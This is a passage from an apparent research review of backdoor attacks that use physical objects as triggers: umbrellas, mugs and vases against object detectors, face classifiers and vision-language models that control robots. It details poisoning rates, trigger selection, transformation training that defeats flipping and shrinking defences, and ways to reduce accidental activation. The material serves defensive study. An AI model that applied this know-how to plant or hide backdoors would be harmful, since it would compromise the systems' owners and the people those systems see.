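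It is also unclear how much the different views helped. In training, the fixed patch appeared only in one corner, but the test moved both triggers across the image, so random placement could explain most or even all of the mug's advantage. Training on a single view of the mug at random sizes and positions would have shown how much the additional views contributed. The team's ablation study changed only the target class, so it did not isolate the effect of the views. Average success across the image was 82.6% for "person", 86.8% for "bottle" and 86.1% for "motorbike".

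The varied trigger also reduced accuracy on clean images slightly more than the fixed patch did. Mean average precision, a common measure of a detector's accuracy, was 72.2 for the clean model. Averaged over the six goals, it fell to 71.0 with the fixed patch and 69.9 with the mug. Liu and colleagues' claim that their attack preserves accuracy better than its rivals is true only of the average of three rival attacks, two of which did much worse than the fixed patch.

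### A person under an umbrella

The trigger in *CIS-BA* is a person holding an umbrella overhead. When it is present, the detector either labels the person as a stop sign or fails to detect them, depending on the attacker's goal. The attacker changes only the labels of existing training images and does not control training.

The researchers searched the 118,287 training images in MS COCO for people and umbrellas whose labelled boxes met three conditions:

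umbrella's left edge < person's left edge < umbrella's right edge

umbrella's left edge < person's right edge < umbrella's right edge

umbrella's top edge < person's top edge < umbrella's bottom edge

Image coordinates start at the top left, so the third condition means the top of the person's head is level with part of the umbrella. The search found 3,645 suitable pairs in 1,779 images, 1.5% of the collection. As with the earlier search for tables with pencils on them, the attacker got a wide variety of examples, here with many different people, umbrellas and viewpoints, without taking new photographs.

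Distance hardly affects these conditions. Suppose the umbrella spans pixels 100 to 300 across the image and the person spans 150 to 250. At twice the distance, both are about half as wide, so the umbrella might span 50 to 150 and the person 75 to 125, which is still within the umbrella's width. A round umbrella is also about equally wide from every side, and a change in light does not move either object's edges. But the relation can fail if the person tilts the umbrella or the camera points down from above. The detector must also recognise both objects, and darkness or distance can prevent that.

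The team recorded six videos with an iPhone 13 to test changes in light, distance and angle. The last column gives the lowest and highest success rates for two detectors, YOLOv3 and YOLOv8, and both attack goals.

| Video | Frames | Light | Distance | Direction the person faced | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,920 | Indoor | 1–11 m | Up to 90° either way | 99.84–100% |
| 2 | 660 | Backlit corridor | 4–12 m | Towards the camera | 100% |
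| 3 | 720 | Strong sunlight | 3–9 m | 45° left to 90° right | 99.57–100% |
| 4 | 660 | Outdoor shade and strong sunlight | 4–8 m | Towards the camera | 99.85–100% |
| 5 | 1,140 | Indoor | 5.5 m | Full turn | 95.70–100% |
| 6 | 780 | Indoor | 1–17 m | Towards the camera | 96.37–99.52% |

The researchers describe the fall in success rate in the last two videos as only 5%, which roughly matches the worst result, a success rate of 95.70%. But averaged over both detectors and both goals, the rate fell by less than two percentage points. YOLOv3 was almost unaffected by the full turn, so nearly all of the decline in video 5 came from YOLOv8.

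These are the highest success rates measured with a real camera under such varied conditions, but they come from very little footage. The phone recorded 60 frames per second, so the first four videos (3,960 frames) last 66 seconds and all six last 98 seconds. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, and a second walk past the same camera could give a noticeably different result. The hardest conditions also never occurred together. The full turn and the 17 m range were both filmed indoors, while the sunny videos went no farther than 9 m.

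The team did not test another attack on the same videos, saying that differences in triggers and strategies made direct comparison difficult. They contrast their 17 m range with a 10 m limit in earlier work, but that work used a different trigger and setup. They also report no result for a clean detector, which might miss some distant people anyway. That omission matters less when the goal is to label the person as a stop sign, because a clean detector would rarely make that mistake.

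Three more videos varied the umbrella's position relative to the person, using two people and two umbrellas indoors at 5.5 m. Across 7,921 frames with the umbrella in a valid position, the attack's success rate ranged from 91.90% to 99.42%. When the umbrella was outside the defined positions, the person disappeared in at most 4.47% of frames, so poor footage cannot explain the successes at this distance. Most of the failures the researchers examined were close to the boundary of a valid position, with one edge of a box almost level with another. How a person holds the umbrella may therefore affect this trigger's reliability more than the weather does.

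The detector's internal outputs suggest that it learned to combine the person and the umbrella. YOLOv3 makes predictions on grids of different sizes, and the response to the trigger appeared on a 40 by 40 grid but not on a finer 80 by 80 grid. The researchers suggest that each cell in the finer grid takes in too small an area to include both objects.

### Vases and cups in simulated robots

In *BEAT*, Zhan, Ha and colleagues (2025) attacked household robots controlled by vision-language models, testing only in simulation. In one environment, the trigger was a vase, and the backdoor made the robot abandon its task, pick up the vase and drop it. The training data showed vases in 33 positions across 12 scenes.

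The team also trained the models on pairs of images from the same moment, one with the vase and one without. The models learned to prefer the attacker's action when the vase was present and the ordinary action otherwise. These pairs include the same difficult view without the trigger and with the correct response, which PTB's training data lacked. They raised the vase attack's success rate from 40.2% to 59.2% on Qwen2-VL and from 69.0% to 80.8% on InternVL3.

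The researchers trained only the language part of these two models, not the vision part, so the models' ability to recognise a vase from different sides must come largely from their earlier training.

Vases could activate the backdoor even when partly out of view. Zhan and colleagues show one successful example in which only part of the vase is visible, and two more in scenes with several different-looking vases. But they give no success rate for such images, and they list small or partly obstructed vases among the main reasons the backdoor failed to activate, so the examples don't show that a partly visible vase is a reliable trigger.

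In a second environment, the trigger was a knife. It activated the backdoor 92.3% of the time across 27 tasks that placed it in unusual locations such as bathrooms and gardens. Unlike the vase, the knife had a numbered box around it, because this environment marks relevant objects that way. The box made the knife much easier for the model to find than it would be in an ordinary photograph.

An, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *FlowHijack*, attacked a model called π0, which turns camera images and written instructions into movements of a robot arm. One trigger was a cup turned upside down. They changed the cup's size and position after training and counted the share of tasks that failed:

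- At 50%, 100% and 200% of its original size, the cup caused failure in more than 95% of tasks. At 1% of its size, the rate was 21%.
- In each of three positions, the rate was at least 95%.
- When the cup was upright or lying on its side, the rate was about 10%.

Changing an object's apparent size from 50% to 200% is equivalent to moving it from twice the original distance to half of it. The model still responded to the cup across that range even though the cup had only one size in training, which again suggests that it used what it had already learned about cups. The results for upright and fallen cups show that it responded to the cup's orientation as well as its presence.

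These tests used the group of simulated tasks in which the upside-down cup worked best. Before any change in size or position, the cup caused failure in 100% of those tasks, compared with 64.4% to 91.1% in the three other groups. An and colleagues also demonstrated the attack on a real Franka robot arm, but they measured the effects of size, position and orientation in simulation.

An object's state can also be harder for a model to learn as a trigger than a fixed pattern. BadVLA, an older attack, caused failure in at least 95% of tasks when the trigger was a white patch, but in only 11.2% to 68.9% when it was the upside-down cup. An and colleagues suggest that the model's vision system has learned to treat upright and upside-down cups as similar, while BadVLA relies on separating them. The general knowledge that helps a model recognise a cup from many angles can therefore make the trigger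 harder to distinguish.

### Data, access and test conditions

None of the five papers tests its method against any of the other four. The table shows how much their requirements and tests differ.

| Study | Trigger | Training data | Attacker's access | Conditions tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Basketball | Generated variants in 10% of images | Controls training | Real camera, 1–5 m, wide range of angles |
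| Liu and colleagues | Mug | Photographed views pasted into 30% or 70% of images | Controls training | Edited images, varied position, two sizes |
| *CIS-BA* | Person under an umbrella | Existing images, labels changed in 1.5% | Changes labels only | Real camera, 1–17 m, full turn, indoor and outdoor light |
| Zhan and colleagues | Vase or knife | Simulated robot actions with and without the trigger | Fine-tunes the model | Simulation, varied scenes and placements |
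| An and colleagues | Upside-down cup | Simulated robot actions | Controls fine-tuning | Simulation, varied size, position and orientation |

The umbrella attack needs the least access, but it depends on what the victim's dataset already contains. It became reliable only when at least 0.9% of the training images showed the relation, which is about 1,065 images in a dataset the size of MS COCO. An attacker who can change only labels cannot add images to reach that threshold.

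The attacker's level of access also affected the results in Zhan and colleagues' tests. To train GPT-4o, they had to use OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which did not support their method of training on image pairs. The knife attack succeeded 32.4% of the time on GPT-4o, compared with 74.1% to 77.9% on the two models they could train themselves. The vase attack succeeded 55.8% of the time on GPT-4o.

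Dao and colleagues have come closest to directly comparing fixed and varied triggers for image classifiers, because they tested both on the same real objects. But they did not report success by distance or angle, so it is unknown whether a classifier trained on their 30 or fewer poisoned photographs would respond to the trigger across as wide a range of views as the basketball detector did.

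## Accidental activation and defence by transforming images

A detector trained with many different basketballs as the trigger learns a looser rule than one trained with a single fixed pattern, and that rule may also cover a volleyball or a round orange lamp. An attacker who trains for reliability therefore risks accidental activation. However, a defender can break a strict rule by slightly altering each image before it reaches the model.

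### Measuring activation by lookalikes

The unintended activation rate is the share of images without the intended trigger in which something else activates the backdoor. Researchers usually measure it with lookalikes, which are objects that resemble the trigger:

unintended activation rate = Pr[ f(x) = target class ]

Here x is an image that contains a lookalike but not the trigger, and its true label is not the target class. The rate needs a baseline because a weak model may predict the target class anyway, as Pasquini and Böhme's age estimator did.

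Even a model without a backdoor can confuse people who wear similar things. *Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in the Physical World* (Dao, Le and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper on the photographs of ten volunteers described above, reports an example. One volunteer wore black glasses in most of their training photographs. Before the team added any poisoned images, a ResNet50 network misidentified another volunteer in sunglasses as that person 26% of the time.

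### Headbands, hats and other people's sunglasses

Few studies of physical triggers report an unintended activation rate. Li and colleagues do not give one for their models trained with image transformations. Zhang and colleagues tested distance and angle with a real basketball, so their results cannot show how the detector would respond to other balls.

Wenger and colleagues made the most detailed measurements, photographing people in 26 common accessories, including masks, scarves, headbands and jewellery. More than half of these activated the bandana backdoor over 50% of the time, and headbands and hats did so especially often.

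The sunglasses backdoor was more selective. The same 26 accessories activated it 20% of the time on average, and 14 of 15 other pairs of sunglasses never did. Wenger and colleagues traced this to three volunteers who wore ordinary glasses in the clean training photographs, from which the model learned that glasses alone do not indicate the target person. When the team removed these volunteers and retrained the models, all 15 pairs activated the backdoor every time, and the average for the other accessories rose above 50%. The new models also chose among seven people instead of ten, but that alone is unlikely to explain a jump from zero to 100%.

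A trigger can therefore be reliable without similar objects also activating the backdoor. In the team's main tests, the intended sunglasses worked almost every time, while nearly every other pair failed to activate it. How readily lookalikes activate a backdoor seems to depend heavily on which objects appear in the clean images. Nobody has trained a series of increasingly tolerant backdoors and measured the rates of intended and accidental activation for each, so the size of the trade-off between reliability and accidental activation is unknown.

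Dao and colleagues measured two kinds of accidental activation. Their attack was meant to work only when one person, the source, wore the trigger, so the backdoor should not activate for anyone else wearing it or for the source in a similar accessory. They tested a fake beard and a pair of sunglasses, using different source and target people for each.

| Trigger | Attack trained to ignore other wearers | Source wearing the trigger | Other people wearing the trigger | Source wearing a lookalike |
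|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake beard | No | 98.7% | 12.5% | 50.8% |
| Fake beard | Yes | 98.7% | 3.9% | 49.7% |
| Sunglasses | No | 97.5% | 13.9% | 0.7% |
| Sunglasses | Yes | 97.5% | 2.5% | 0.9% |

The 0.7% for sunglasses is less reassuring than it looks, because the lookalikes tested included a headband, which is easy to tell apart from sunglasses. Dao and colleagues chose three lookalikes for each trigger, call their selection "entirely subjective", and warn against using the rates to rank triggers.

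### Triggers that are already everywhere

A common object used as a trigger can activate a backdoor by accident, even without a lookalike. In *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, Wenger and colleagues identified jeans as a possible trigger because they often appear in public photographs alongside motorcycles, guitars and skateboards. Attackers could therefore easily find images to poison, but strangers wearing jeans would often activate the backdoor unintentionally.

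The umbrella attack in *CIS-BA* has the same problem. Its low measured rate of false activations excludes people who happen to be standing under an umbrella. If such pairs of people and umbrellas were as common as in MS COCO, 10,000 images would contain about 150 complete triggers. The backdoor would activate in about 138 of them at 91.90%, the lowest success rate measured for valid positions. The number could be much higher on a rainy street.

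### How accidents could expose a backdoor

The following example uses invented numbers. Suppose a system classifies 10,000 images a day, 1% of them contain a lookalike, and the backdoor activates in 30% of those:

10,000 × 0.01 × 0.30 = 30 unexplained errors a day

If the model already makes 100 ordinary errors a day, the total rises to 130 and accuracy falls from 99.0% to 98.7%. Few owners would investigate such a small drop. But all 30 extra errors have the same label. If the ordinary errors are spread evenly over 50 labels, each label receives two wrong images a day, except the target label, which receives 32. An owner who sorts the errors by label would see the difference at once, and most of the images wrongly given the target label would show the lookalike.

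Testing before deployment could also expose the backdoor if the test images include lookalikes. Portraits without hats or headbands would not activate it. At the same invented rates, a set of 1,000 images would contain ten lookalikes, and the chance that at least one activates the backdoor is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%. But the expected number of errors is only three, which a tester could easily dismiss.

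A purpose-made test would reveal more. If a tester photographed each of Wenger and colleagues' 26 accessories once, a model with the bandana backdoor should give at least seven wrong answers, all naming the same person. The tester would not need to know or guess the real trigger.

### Teaching the model what is not a trigger

Attackers can reduce these accidents by adding correctly labelled counterexamples to the training data. Wenger and colleagues photographed their volunteers in five other bandanas, labelled the pictures with the wearers' real names and retrained the models. Unintended activations fell substantially but did not disappear. The team does not report an attack success rate for the retrained models, so it is unclear whether retraining also made the trigger bandana less reliable.

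Dao and colleagues calculated their poisoned images to make the source's trigger photographs look like the target to the model, and added a penalty whenever other people's trigger photographs did so too. As the table shows, the penalty cut activations by other wearers from 12.5% to 3.9% for the beard and from 13.9% to 2.5% for the sunglasses, without lowering attack success.

It had almost no effect on lookalikes. An attacker can ask other people to pose wearing the trigger, but cannot anticipate every beard or headband that will pass the camera. Dao and colleagues think activations by other wearers are the greater danger to an attacker, because an innocent person the system misidentifies may report the problem.

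### Flipping and shrinking the image

A defender who does not know the trigger can still move it by transforming the whole image. Li and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by applying two transformations, flipping and shrinking with a black border, to images before the trained model classified them. They had used the same two transformations in their transformation training.

Flipping the image reduced the success rate of the static *BadNets* corner patch from 100% to 1.1% on VGG-19 and 0.8% on ResNet-34. Shrinking the image by four pixels reduced the rate to 1.6% and 1.5%, but shrinking it by two pixels reduced the rate only to 22.7% and 14.9%.

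Flipping lowered clean accuracy by less than one percentage point, while the four-pixel shrink lowered it from 91.9% to 87.6% on VGG-19 and from 94.1% to 91.4% on ResNet-34. CIFAR-10 suits flipping unusually well because its objects, such as deer, stay in the same class when mirrored. Mirroring can change the class of a traffic sign, for example by making "turn left" look like "turn right".

The defences need neither the model's weights nor any clean images, so a customer who can only send pictures to someone else's model could use them. They also take almost no time, whereas Li and colleagues needed roughly 8 to 22 hours to run Neural Cleanse, a method that tries to reconstruct the trigger and remove it from the model.

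Flipping did not weaken their attack with correctly labelled images, because its trigger is symmetrical and the mirrored version was the same pattern in the same place. The attack's success rate on VGG-19 was 95.6% before flipping and 95.7% afterwards, but shrinking the images by four pixels reduced it to 3.7%. Many worn objects are also roughly symmetrical. A centred face in sunglasses looks much the same when mirrored, so flipping would probably do little against that trigger.

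### Backdoors trained to survive the defence

Li and colleagues also tried both defences on their transformation-trained models, which the table compares with ordinary backdoored ones. Each cell gives the attack success rate on VGG-19, then on ResNet-34. "Blended" is a faint version of the corner patch.

| Attack | Training | No defence | Flipped | Shrunk by 2 pixels | Shrunk by 4 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
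| BadNets | Static | 100%, 100% | 1.1%, 0.8% | 22.7%, 14.9% | 1.6%, 1.5% |
| BadNets | Transformed | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% |
| Blended | Static | 100%, 100% | 0.9%, 0.8% | 40.8%, 18.2% | 1.8%, 1.8% |
| Blended | Transformed | 99.9%, 100% | 99.9%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 98.7%, 99.5% |
| Correct labels, symmetrical trigger | Static | 95.6%, 98.7% | 95.7%, 98.8% | 67.1%, 24.2% | 3.7%, 4.8% |
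| Correct labels, symmetrical trigger | Transformed | 86.0%, 96.4% | 86.3%, 97.3% | 97.2%, 97.4% | 90.9%, 98.7% |

Transformation training made both defences nearly useless. The defender could still reduce attack success sharply by shrinking images by more than the four pixels used in training, but the attacker can train on a wider range. When Li and colleagues increased the maximum shrink in training, the BadNets and blended attacks still worked almost every time. Only the attack with correctly labelled images, which used far fewer poisoned images, became weaker. Stronger transformations also reduce the defender's accuracy on clean images, so an attacker who can poison many images has the advantage.

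The results also imply that a backdoor test that flips each image and checks whether its label changes would miss a transformation-trained backdoor. A static corner patch would give "deer" before the flip and the true label after it, so the test would catch it, but a transformation-trained backdoor would give "deer" both times.

Comparing answers also produces false alarms. The four-pixel shrink lowered VGG-19's clean accuracy by 4.3 points, so the model's answer must have changed from right to wrong on at least 430 of every 10,000 clean images. A tester would have to distinguish these from the few real attacks.

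Transforming images in several ways and at several strengths makes it harder for an attacker to prepare for every change, but it does not account for a different trigger. Feng and colleagues showed that a backdoor trained with one trigger can later be activated by a family of others, so a model that ignores an altered copy of the known trigger may still have a working backdoor.

### When the transformation is the trigger

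Transforming an image can even activate a backdoor. In *BATT*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2022) used a transformation as the trigger. In one version, they rotated 5% of the training images by 16° anticlockwise and gave them the target label. They rotated the other images by random angles of up to 10° in either direction and kept their true labels, so that not every rotation would activate the backdoor.

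On a collection of German traffic signs, the 16° rotation activated the backdoor on 99.97% of images. The model's accuracy on clean images was 97.32%, compared with 97.51% for a model without a backdoor. A version that shifted images six pixels to the right worked almost as well. The team also photographed real signs with an iPhone at several angles. The model labelled every sign at the trigger angle "speed limit 30" and classified the others correctly, but the paper does not give the number of photographs.

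Angles close to 16° also activated the backdoor, so a bent signpost, a slanted camera or a defender who randomly rotates incoming images could set it off by accident. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that every angle from 14° to 18° activates the backdoor and the defender rotates each image by a random amount between −20° and 20°. A tenth of upright images would then receive the target label. That would seriously reduce the system's accuracy, but it would also make the backdoor obvious.

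### Defences on photographed triggers

No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested flipping or shrinking with padding on photographed triggers. These defences may well perform poorly there, because they are most effective against attacks that were already unlikely to work through a real camera. Unless the software crops and rescales the subject, a backdoor that fails after a four-pixel shrink would also fail when the person wearing the trigger takes a small step back from the camera.

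The victim's own training can weaken the defence further. If it includes routine flips, as it did for Wenger and colleagues, the model has already learned to handle the flips that a defender later applies to the test photographs.

Wenger and colleagues tested STRIP, a defence that blends each incoming image with random clean ones and checks whether the model's answer changes. A bold digital stamp stays visible in the blend and keeps forcing the target label, so an unusually stable answer indicates a trigger. With the threshold set to flag 5% of clean images, STRIP detected only 11% of photographs with the outlined tattoo and 41% of those with sunglasses. Detection rates for the other four triggers fell between these. Wenger and colleagues explain that real objects are harder to see after blending, so the model's answers vary as they would for a clean image.

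STRIP detects triggers that still work after the image is altered, whereas the shrinking defence relies on the alteration to disable them. A trigger trained to tolerate more changes might therefore survive shrinking but become easier to detect with STRIP, although no one has tested this with real objects.

Dao and colleagues found STRIP even less effective against their attack, which alters training images but labels them correctly. It flagged none of the photographs with the trigger and 6.7% of those without it. Another method, which looks for the smallest part of an image that can produce the model's answer, caught 79.6% of the trigger photographs but also flagged 65.3% of the clean ones. A company using it would have to turn away or recheck about two out of three ordinary users.
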